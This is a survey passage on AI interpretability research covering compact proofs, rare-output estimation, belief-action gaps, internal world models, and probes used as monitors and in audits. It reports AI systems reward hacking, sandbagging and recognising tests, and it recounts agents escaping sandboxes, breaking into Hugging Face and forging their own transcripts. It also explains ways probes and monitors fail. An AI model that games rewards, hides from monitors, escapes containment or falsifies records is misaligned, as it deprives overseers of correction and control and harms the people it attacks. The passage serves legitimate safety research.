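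Each model has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to each other number by about 3.4. For the input 10, 9, 9, 9, the head puts roughly $3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 53\%$ of its attention on the 10, so the output narrowly favours 10. When the largest number is well ahead of the others, it gets nearly all the attention.

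The proofs use this explanation to skip cases. For example, the team showed that a model is right on an input if it is right on certain simplified inputs with at most three different numbers. For anything the explanation leaves out, a proof has to assume the worst. The table gives the average result for four proof strategies:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
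| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a margin is $y$ and another is $-y$, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. These parts always add up to 0, but taking the worst case of each separately gives $0 + (-10) = -10$, because the first worst case uses $y = 0$ and the second uses $y = 10$. Moving the shared part into one term before taking the worst cases avoids this error.

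Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful explanations tend to give tighter bounds at the same proof length. Proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging both accuracy and simplicity. Unlike an ablation that inserts average activations, a proof can't rely on the assumption that the unexplained parts are harmless.

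The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up in the worst-case bound. When the team approximated each of several matrices separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. This was already a problem in a model with one attention head and no MLP, and would probably be much worse in a language model.

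*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search for circuits in vision models and prove that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. The proof covers untested inputs within that region, but not inputs outside it.

### Estimating rare outputs

A less ambitious aim is to estimate how often a model will produce a particular output, even one too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random inputs, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and chose output tokens that the model rated most likely on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution.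 The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs, so simple sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution $q$, under which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's output, $t$ is the rare token and $p$ is the original distribution. If 1% of inputs from $q$ produce the token, and each of these is 10,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, the estimate is $0.01/10{,}000$, or one in a million.

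Estimating an output's probability by searching for inputs that produce it works only if the search can find them. Activation extrapolation avoids the search by modelling the activations. One version splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose the network outputs a token when the contributions of the two parts add up to more than 9, and the only samples are (5, 1) and (1, 5). Both samples sum to 6, but recombining their parts gives sums of 6, 10, 2 and 6, for an estimated probability of 25%. With $n$ samples there are $n^2$ combinations. The estimate will be too high if the network never makes both parts large at once.

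In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling did better than the approach that uses activations, and both beat simple sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in using activations because it is sometimes infeasible to find an input that produces a given output. For example, SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given code is infeasible, but treating the code as random gives a sensible estimate of its probability, $2^{-256}$.

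This could matter for a model that behaves well in tests and badly after deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. Their experiments covered only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, which is far simpler than that.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. On the same benchmark, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations tended to overestimate. Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If the margin passes each of five successive thresholds in a tenth of the cases that passed the one before,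 the estimate is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. This method did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, recombining activations did better because its errors tended to be overestimates. A weakness of the staged method is that it samples from a simplified model of the activations, which can miss how they vary together.

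Researchers can sometimes estimate a network's behaviour without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights to calculate how the mean, variance and more complex statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, this method estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. However, the networks had random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation does not account for, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

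Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling on full-size chat models to estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a given question would be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely token, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when the team sampled 10,000 answers to each.

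To avoid taking so many samples, they steered the model towards harmful answers and weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the steered one. An answer with a probability of 0.02 in the steered model and 0.00002 in the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. Because the weights correct for the steering, the steering direction doesn't have to match how the original model produces harmful answers, and a poor direction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

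Rephrasing a request, without trying to trick the model, could also change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to the risk of another, but Angell and colleagues could use estimates for many requests to predict the average and worst-case risk on new ones.

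## From represented beliefs to choices in games and agent tasks

A model only has to output what it represents to answer a factual question, but to choose an action it must combine a belief about its situation with a goal and a rule for choosing. It can therefore act badly even when its belief is accurate. An agent makes many such choices in a row, and each token it writes changes the input it uses to compute its next activations.

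Suppose two players choose between actions A and B at the same time, and the first player earns these points:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Player plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the player believes that the opponent will play A with probability $p$, the expected payoffs are

$$E[\text{A}] = 3.7p + 9.1(1-p), \qquad E[\text{B}] = 8.5p + 4.2(1-p)$$

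With $p = 0.7$, A is worth 5.32 points and B is worth 7.21, so B is the best response to this belief. A player who holds this belief but picks A 60% of the time expects 6.08 points. B is the best response whenever $p$ is above about 0.505, so the belief doesn't have to be precise.

### Inferring what an opponent will do

These payoffs come from a prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026). They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of games:

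- repeated games with a payoff table, against an opponent whose strategy the model has to infer from earlier rounds;
- a poker variant with three players and 20 numbered cards, in which each player sees only their own card;
- The Chameleon, a party game in which everyone except one player knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

The team extracted the models' beliefs about the hidden facts in two ways. They applied a linear probe to the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They also gave the model the same history and asked it about the hidden fact. The probe was more accurate than asking for four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the team had no trained probe, so they compared the activation with the embeddings of the possible words.

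As in earlier comparisons between probes and answers, the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples. The team also trained a linear predictor on the raw game information instead of activations. It predicted the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past actions, nearly as well as the probe did, but it did no better than chance on the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating). For these, Llama's activations contain the result of some computation on the prompt.

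Sobotka and colleagues use the term "observation-belief gap" for the difference between the truth and the recovered belief. This gap grew when the inference needed more steps. When the prompt described two types of opponent with different strategies, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type also played differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

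Beliefs also responded less well to evidence as games went on. Suppose type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. If the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of type 1 by 0.28/0.63, or 0.44, so an even chance becomes 31%. In general, if $b_t$ is the belief after round $t$, $a_t$ the opponent's action and $\pi_i$ the strategy of type $i$, the correct update is

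$$\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}$$

By round 10, the correlation between the probed updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's later updates tended to be too small.

### What the models could have earned

The belief-action gap is the failure to turn such beliefs into good choices. To measure it, the team computed the best response to each extracted belief in 1,000 games with random payoff tables, then compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response to the probed belief would have earned more in about 95% of the games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, as a player would by picking the better action about two thirds of the time, regardless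 of the stakes.

The 95% figure makes the shortfall sound worse than it is. A best response always takes one action, whereas the model spreads its probability over both, so even a model that took the better action 99% of the time would fall slightly short in every game. The conclusion was the same when the team considered only the model's most likely action, but the size of the shortfall is more informative than its frequency.

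The gap also includes errors that have nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. When payoffs are random, half of the games have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses badly in those games has failed to compare the payoffs. Llama was also biased towards the label A. When the best response was labelled A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was labelled B, the probability was lower and varied widely. Swapping the order of the options did not remove this bias.

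Steering with the probe's weights had a modest effect. In the games with payoff tables, it moved the models' choices closer to how they play against the intended kind of opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss was about 50%. Stating the probed belief in the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Part of the models' difficulty therefore seems to be working out which action a belief favours.

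### Whether the probed belief governs the action

Steering may have had little effect because the probe found only part of a richer representation that governs the action. Consistent with this, Llama chose the best response most often, 94% of the time, in the condition where the opponent's type was hardest to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have worked directly from the opponent's past actions and the payoffs, without representing the type.

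They reply that they use "belief" to mean the most accurate estimate a linear probe can read at the point where the model chooses. Every later component also starts with a linear map, so it can access this information. A model can fail to convert beliefs into actions because the representation that governs the action omits this information. They add that the payoff comparison involves no intervention and gives the same result for beliefs the models state in words.

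The reply makes a convincing case that the models leave useful information unused, but it does not establish that a model holds a belief in the ordinary sense and then ignores it. The payoff comparison uses beliefs about the opponent's strategy, and a simple count of past actions would work almost as well as those beliefs.

The gap was smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have increased its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly lost the preference for one letter.

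### Correct calculations and a poor choice

A model that reasons in writing can also calculate correctly and then choose badly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this knowing-doing gap with a bandit task. Each of several buttons pays a random reward with an unknown average, and the model has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

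$$\text{UCB} = \bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the button's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the player has pressed it and $t$ is the current step. An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write down the algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. In 87% of cases, its scores identified the right button. But it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one response, it gave the untried buttons an infinite score and the green button 1.47, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it.

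Both the knowledge and the choice appear in the text here, so the test does not compare an internal state with an output. In the example, the model drew a false conclusion from correct scores before it acted. The test still counts this as knowing because it checks only the scores.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward smaller Gemma models for their results in the task. After training, the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the prompt repeated an action up to ten times, the share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%. An extra reward for trying new buttons raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

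The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27B model and trained the 2B and 9B models, so the evidence is indirect. Making the models start by trying every button improved performance the most and brought the 27B model close to the UCB algorithm. Much of the gap may therefore come from too little exploration rather than a general inability to act on calculations.

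*PaperGuide* (2026) makes a more direct comparison in a task with three options. A 7B agent trained to read scientific papers made the right choice after 50.3% of its correct calculations, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models calculated correctly on fewer than 17% of steps, so these percentages cover only a small part of their behaviour.

### Reading a situation and acting in it

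Agents make similar errors in more realistic tasks. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 18 systems on 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web navigation and other settings. Most of the systems choose from a list of actions in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. For each situation, the team asked separately for the next action and for relevant facts, such as whether the last action had succeeded. When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they had answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of cases. GPT-6.1, which does reason before it answers, had the highest share.

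These shares are high partly because the systems rarely misread anything. GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94% of situations, so about 94% of its errors would have occurred in those situations if misreading had no effect on its choices. But it chose wrongly in 10.5% of those situations and in 29.9% of the situations where it got at least one fact wrong. Misreading therefore matters, although it cannot account for most of the errors.

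The factual questions may also have missed something the choice depends on. To address this, the team generated situations in which the facts fully determine the right action. Some models could identify every fact, and could choose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 points when they had to do both at once. A program that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time. This is good evidence that these models failed to combine the information, but it comes from behaviour alone and does not show where in the network the failure occurs.

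Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked inside gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt contained no payoffs, so they inferred from the model's choices a value $g$ for each state. If $q$ is the probed belief about the current state $s$, and $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the belief-action gap is

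$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Suppose the agent gives an 80% probability to a cell where moving right is worth 1 and moving left 0, and a 20% probability to a cell where the values are reversed. Moving right is worth 0.8 on average and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. The probe's accuracy on the agent's exact location also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%, so the decoded belief did not become sharper. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because the team fitted separate values to the choices before and after reasoning. The first set predicted only 29.2% of new choices, barely better than guessing among four actions, and the second predicted 45.2%. If the values are wrong, the gap is weak evidence of whether the agent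 follows its beliefs.

The team also measured how a choice develops as the model writes. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. The preferred action changed six times on average and then settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also stated a decision, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. When the team inserted part of the reasoning from another decision, the forced choice followed the inserted text. The activation edits they tried had limited control over the choice, which may be because an edit leaves the written reasoning in place, where it can still influence later tokens.

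### Game boards inside a network

Board games make it easier to check a network's beliefs, because the true position is always known. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in the game Othello. The training data included no boards, but nonlinear probes recovered the board state from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different board, the predicted moves changed accordingly, which showed that the network uses this representation.

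Linear probes did poorly at first. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), later work found that the network labels discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. The label of a black disc therefore depends on whose turn it is, so no fixed direction represents "black". Linear probes work when they use these labels, and a simple linear edit is enough to change the predicted moves.

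*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network also predicted legal moves in parts of the game it had not seen in training, which is evidence against simple memorization. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models trained on the game learned similar board features.

However, Othello-GPT is trained only to make legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that a model trained on random legal moves learns to give every legal move equal probability. The edits therefore connect a represented board to the moves it allows, but they don't test whether a network can use the board to choose a good move.

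### A street map with impossible streets

Making legal moves can be weak evidence that a network represents its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without representing anything.

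"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) studies transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a probe recovered the current intersection on 91% of examples. But replacing 10% of the model's turns with the legal turn it assigned the lowest probability reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 6%.

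A model trained on random walks coped much better with detours. Even so, the team could only fit a street map to its routes by adding streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. They reconstructed this map from the model's outputs, not its activations. They also tested whether the model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. It did so only about half of the time.

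The model may have a faulty map, or it may have a good map but fail to track its position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tested this by looking for the map in the activations. In the random-walk model, they found a direction for nearly every intersection. They "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the one for another. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model's next turn was correct for the new intersection. With directions for random intersections, this happened 8% of the time.

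The model also represents the direction of the destination, as a kind of compass. Removing the compass left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations, so a good map alone would not be enough to choose a route. The same measurements in the other two models gave very different results:

| Training routes | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where most teleports worked | Error when steering the compass | Success with detours |
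|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 18° | 63.1% |
| Shortest routes with random variation | 17.1% | 16.9% | 23° | 0.2% |
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 26° | 0.0% |

Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's illegal turns mostly to a weak signal for its position. The model's internal directions for different intersections overlap, so when the signal weakens, noise can activate the wrong intersection. This happens most on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are rare in training. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of ordinary test rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, the share rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so the weak signal explains failures on ordinary rides better than failures on rides with detours.

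The map drawn from the random-walk model's outputs was therefore a poor guide to its internal map. In the models trained on shortest routes, by contrast, most intersections were hard to decode even from the activations. These models do have a working compass, which may help them find good routes without an accurate map until a detour takes them somewhere unfamiliar.

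## Internal readings as evidence in monitoring and audits

An internal reading can be good evidence that an agent is cheating but useless for correcting the behaviour. Suppose a coding agent finds the answer key to its task in a folder and copies it, and a direction for cheating becomes active in the network at the same moment. A monitor can use this direction if it is active when agents cheat and rarely at other times. An investigator wants to know why the agent copied the key. The cause may be the unlocked folder or a training reward for passing tests, and the direction may be only a by-product. An engineer who wants to stop the copying needs an edit that changes the agent's behaviour without disturbing its ordinary work, and subtracting a by-product would not stop the copying.

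### Probes for reward hacking

Copying an answer key is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how common this is and whether it can be detected from activations. Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The rates are probably this high partly because of how reward hacking is defined. The definition covers models that copy a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem, but the examples also include models that recognize an evaluation and reason about its hidden tests.

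The team found a direction that accompanies this behaviour using the difference in means over simple synthetic code examples. To find out what the direction encodes, they looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One is about manufacturers who design computers to be fast on a speed test but not in ordinary use. Another is about an AI system that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by using a nearly imperceptible signal to hide the information it would need later.

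These texts are good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a metric. They also suggest a possible source of false alarms, because in both texts somebody else does the cheating. An agent that reviews a colleague's suspicious code, or reads an instruction not to exploit the tests, might activate the direction too. Even if the direction were active only during the model's own cheating, it could reflect recognition of the act without influencing the decision to cheat.

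Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacking effectively, generalize well beyond their training data, and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning. The probes are also faster and cheaper than having a second language model judge every run. The company wants to use them to pause runs in progress and to find broken or impossible tasks before a model learns to cheat from them, neither of which requires the signal the probes detect to cause the cheating.

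A probe is worth adding only if simpler checks miss something. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic from a reward program with a planted bug. Probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, such as string matching. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment does not show how well probes detect subtle ones. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared monitors on nine tasks and found that probes or classifiers based on word counts beat language-model monitors on six. Word counts do not use activations, so some of that advantage must come from training on examples of the task.

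Language-model monitors are also a strong baseline for detecting reward hacking. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes 10,919 agent runs that METR, an AI evaluation organization, collected from 21 models. The best monitors that only prompt a language model to classify a run reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

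The same data set shows how much a monitor's measured performance depends on the labels. METR presumed that 8,229 of the runs were benign without reviewing them by hand, and expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor would flag the mislabelled runs, and so would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6% on this group. The labels are too inaccurate to be used to distinguish a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% from one with a rate of 0.1%.

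### False alarms when misconduct is rare

That difference matters a great deal when misconduct is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs with misconduct, $d$ the share of these that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of innocent runs that it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here are the results for a made-up monitor that catches 90% of misconduct in a million runs:

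| Runs with misconduct | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 900 | 149,850 | 0.6% |

The first two rows describe the same monitor, with the same AUROC, at two different rates of reward hacking. On benchmarks where half of all runs contain reward hacking, almost every alarm is correct, but when only one run in a thousand contains it, eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

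A monitor that checks a long run repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) looks for reward hacking while the model is still writing, which could allow someone to stop it early. But if a monitor checked an agent at each of 200 steps, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, it would flag $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%, of runs without reward hacking at least once. Successive steps of a run usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but developers still need to measure false alarms per run.

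A common remedy is to send the alarms to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose a second monitor confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones. Of the 10,890 alarms in the table's second row, it would confirm 810 correct ones and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 89%. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If the word "cheating" in a prompt triggers both monitors, the second removes few of the false alarms the word causes.

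### When the model or its inputs change

A probe threshold that gives the intended false-alarm rate may no longer do so after the model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes for harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with a later public version, keeping the probes and thresholds unchanged.

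The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which is equivalent to moving from the second row of the table to the last. Yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons in the study's first phase, but in only 2 of 9 in the second. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

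If the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, so it flags 15% of benign prompts. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same. Tsatsos's finding that probes keep their AUROC on later versions of a model therefore doesn't show that an old threshold still works.

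This failure is easy to detect. Shire and Kim estimated the new false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the scores on stored benign prompts. In a wider set of comparisons across layers, this check detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC, and correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase, without new labels. Checking whether the probe still catches as many harmful prompts does require labelled examples of them.

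A change in the inputs can do more damage, because it can also worsen how a probe ranks them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on maths problems from the MATH data set had an AUROC of only 0.630 on problems from another maths data set, GSM8K, although the model was the same. Probes that compare each activation with a fixed set of reference inputs reached 0.753, but they did no better than standard probes at detecting unsafe content.

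*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo breaks probes that read a single position, because it sharply rotates the activation at the misspelled token, even though the model's text stays fluent. The paper cites an estimate that more than 40% of real user inputs contain typing or grammatical errors. The disturbance fades within a handful of tokens, so reading the activation slightly later fixes the problem. Longer inputs are harder to deal with, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations. Its findings informed the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

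Some probes avoid this failure. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies binding errors, in which a model mixes up which item in its prompt goes with which. Without retraining, a probe predicted these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested when the names, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changed at once, the probe was still better on five models. The task stayed the same throughout, so these changes were milder than the move from a benchmark to real users.

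### Tracing the cause of an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts how two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident. Their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

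The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, so they could not record its activations. They also could not change one circumstance or one activation and run the model again to find out whether the agents would still have attacked.

Henry argues that the people who most needed to examine the model's internals never did. That is a good argument for preserving models after an incident, but weaker evidence that activation monitors would have prevented this one. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

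In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers had access to the model itself. As Henry describes it, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers then steered it away from directions that seemed to encode this suspicion. Some of these directions were the difference between the activations for a sentence that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario. The model then voiced its suspicion less often, and with some of the directions it misbehaved in 8% or 9% of scenarios, although the rate stayed between 0% and 5% in most settings. Steering with random directions neither reduced the voiced suspicion nor increased the misbehaviour.

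The comparison with random directions makes this good evidence that something in those directions restrained the model, but it doesn't show why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) says that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic thinks that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Both accounts predict more misbehaviour once the model no longer suspects a test, so this experiment can't decide between them.

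An investigation can also find a cause outside the model's activations. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples, which developers can check directly and remove.

### What an audit can miss

Auditors have to judge a model before an incident, usually from its behaviour on a set of prompts. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, showed that two models can pass the same safety tests and still differ in how robust they are internally. They altered three small open models to refuse harmful requests as reliably as the originals but comply much more easily when someone changed their internal state. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests can certify and what an intervention reveals.

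A probe trained on the original model to separate refusals from compliant answers worked almost perfectly on both the original and altered versions. It gave them nearly identical scores, so reading the activations did not reveal the difference, and only interventions distinguished them. Random changes of the same size had far less effect than these interventions, so the altered models were not fragile in every direction.

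How much this matters depends on who can make such changes. Anyone can modify a model with public weights, but most users of a closed model can only send it text. Jiang and colleagues also built their models on purpose, as proof that the gap can exist. They do not claim that ordinary training produces it or that prompts alone can exploit it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the safety claims that regulators now ask for, argues more generally that a model that suppresses a property during an evaluation can produce the same behaviour as a model without it. Auditors therefore cannot verify that the property is absent by trying harder to provoke it. Interventions have a similar limit, since an auditor can only try some of the possible changes. (The paper uses "audit gap" differently, to mean the gap between what the law presumes auditors can establish and what their access allows.)

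### Repairs and their side effects

A repair has to fix errors without spoiling answers that were already right. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong, and an edit fixes a share $r$ of these and breaks a share $b$ of the correct ones, accuracy changes by

$$er - (1-e)b$$

If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, an edit that fixes half of those errors but breaks 5% of the correct answers raises accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points (5 gained, 4.5 lost). If the model got 5% wrong, the same edit would lower its accuracy. This is one reason the partial corrections in the clinical triage study were not yet a usable repair.

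Leaving most answers alone can limit the damage. In *Legible Failures*, a probe decodes an answer from the activations, and the method steers the model towards that answer only when it differs from the model's output. This raised the accuracy of all eight models tested, without using the correct answers during the repair. The method can only help if the probe is right more often than the model when they disagree, which researchers can check beforehand on labelled examples.

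Developers can also use a monitor to change what a model learns. Penalizing every hack that the monitor flags can teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines what the model learns from flagged hacks to a separate set of parameters. Developers delete those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion prevented hacks, including some that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The method uses the monitor only to sort training examples, so developers don't need to find the direction that causes the hacking.

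Goodfire has used probes as a training signal to reduce false claims in long answers. It uses them to identify factual claims, classify them as true or false, and check whether the model's corrections succeed. The company reports 58% fewer hallucinations and no decline on standard benchmarks. However, a model trained on a probe's output may learn to produce activations that score well on the probe without making fewer false claims, so only a separate check of the facts can establish that the training worked.

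### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. This means choosing a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finding a task on current models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

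Part of the team's reasoning is that better autoencoders had taught them little. They could reduce the reconstruction error, but did not know how small it had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. Tests on concrete tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of inputs, but they mostly did not. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, the best method was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. The team still recommends autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

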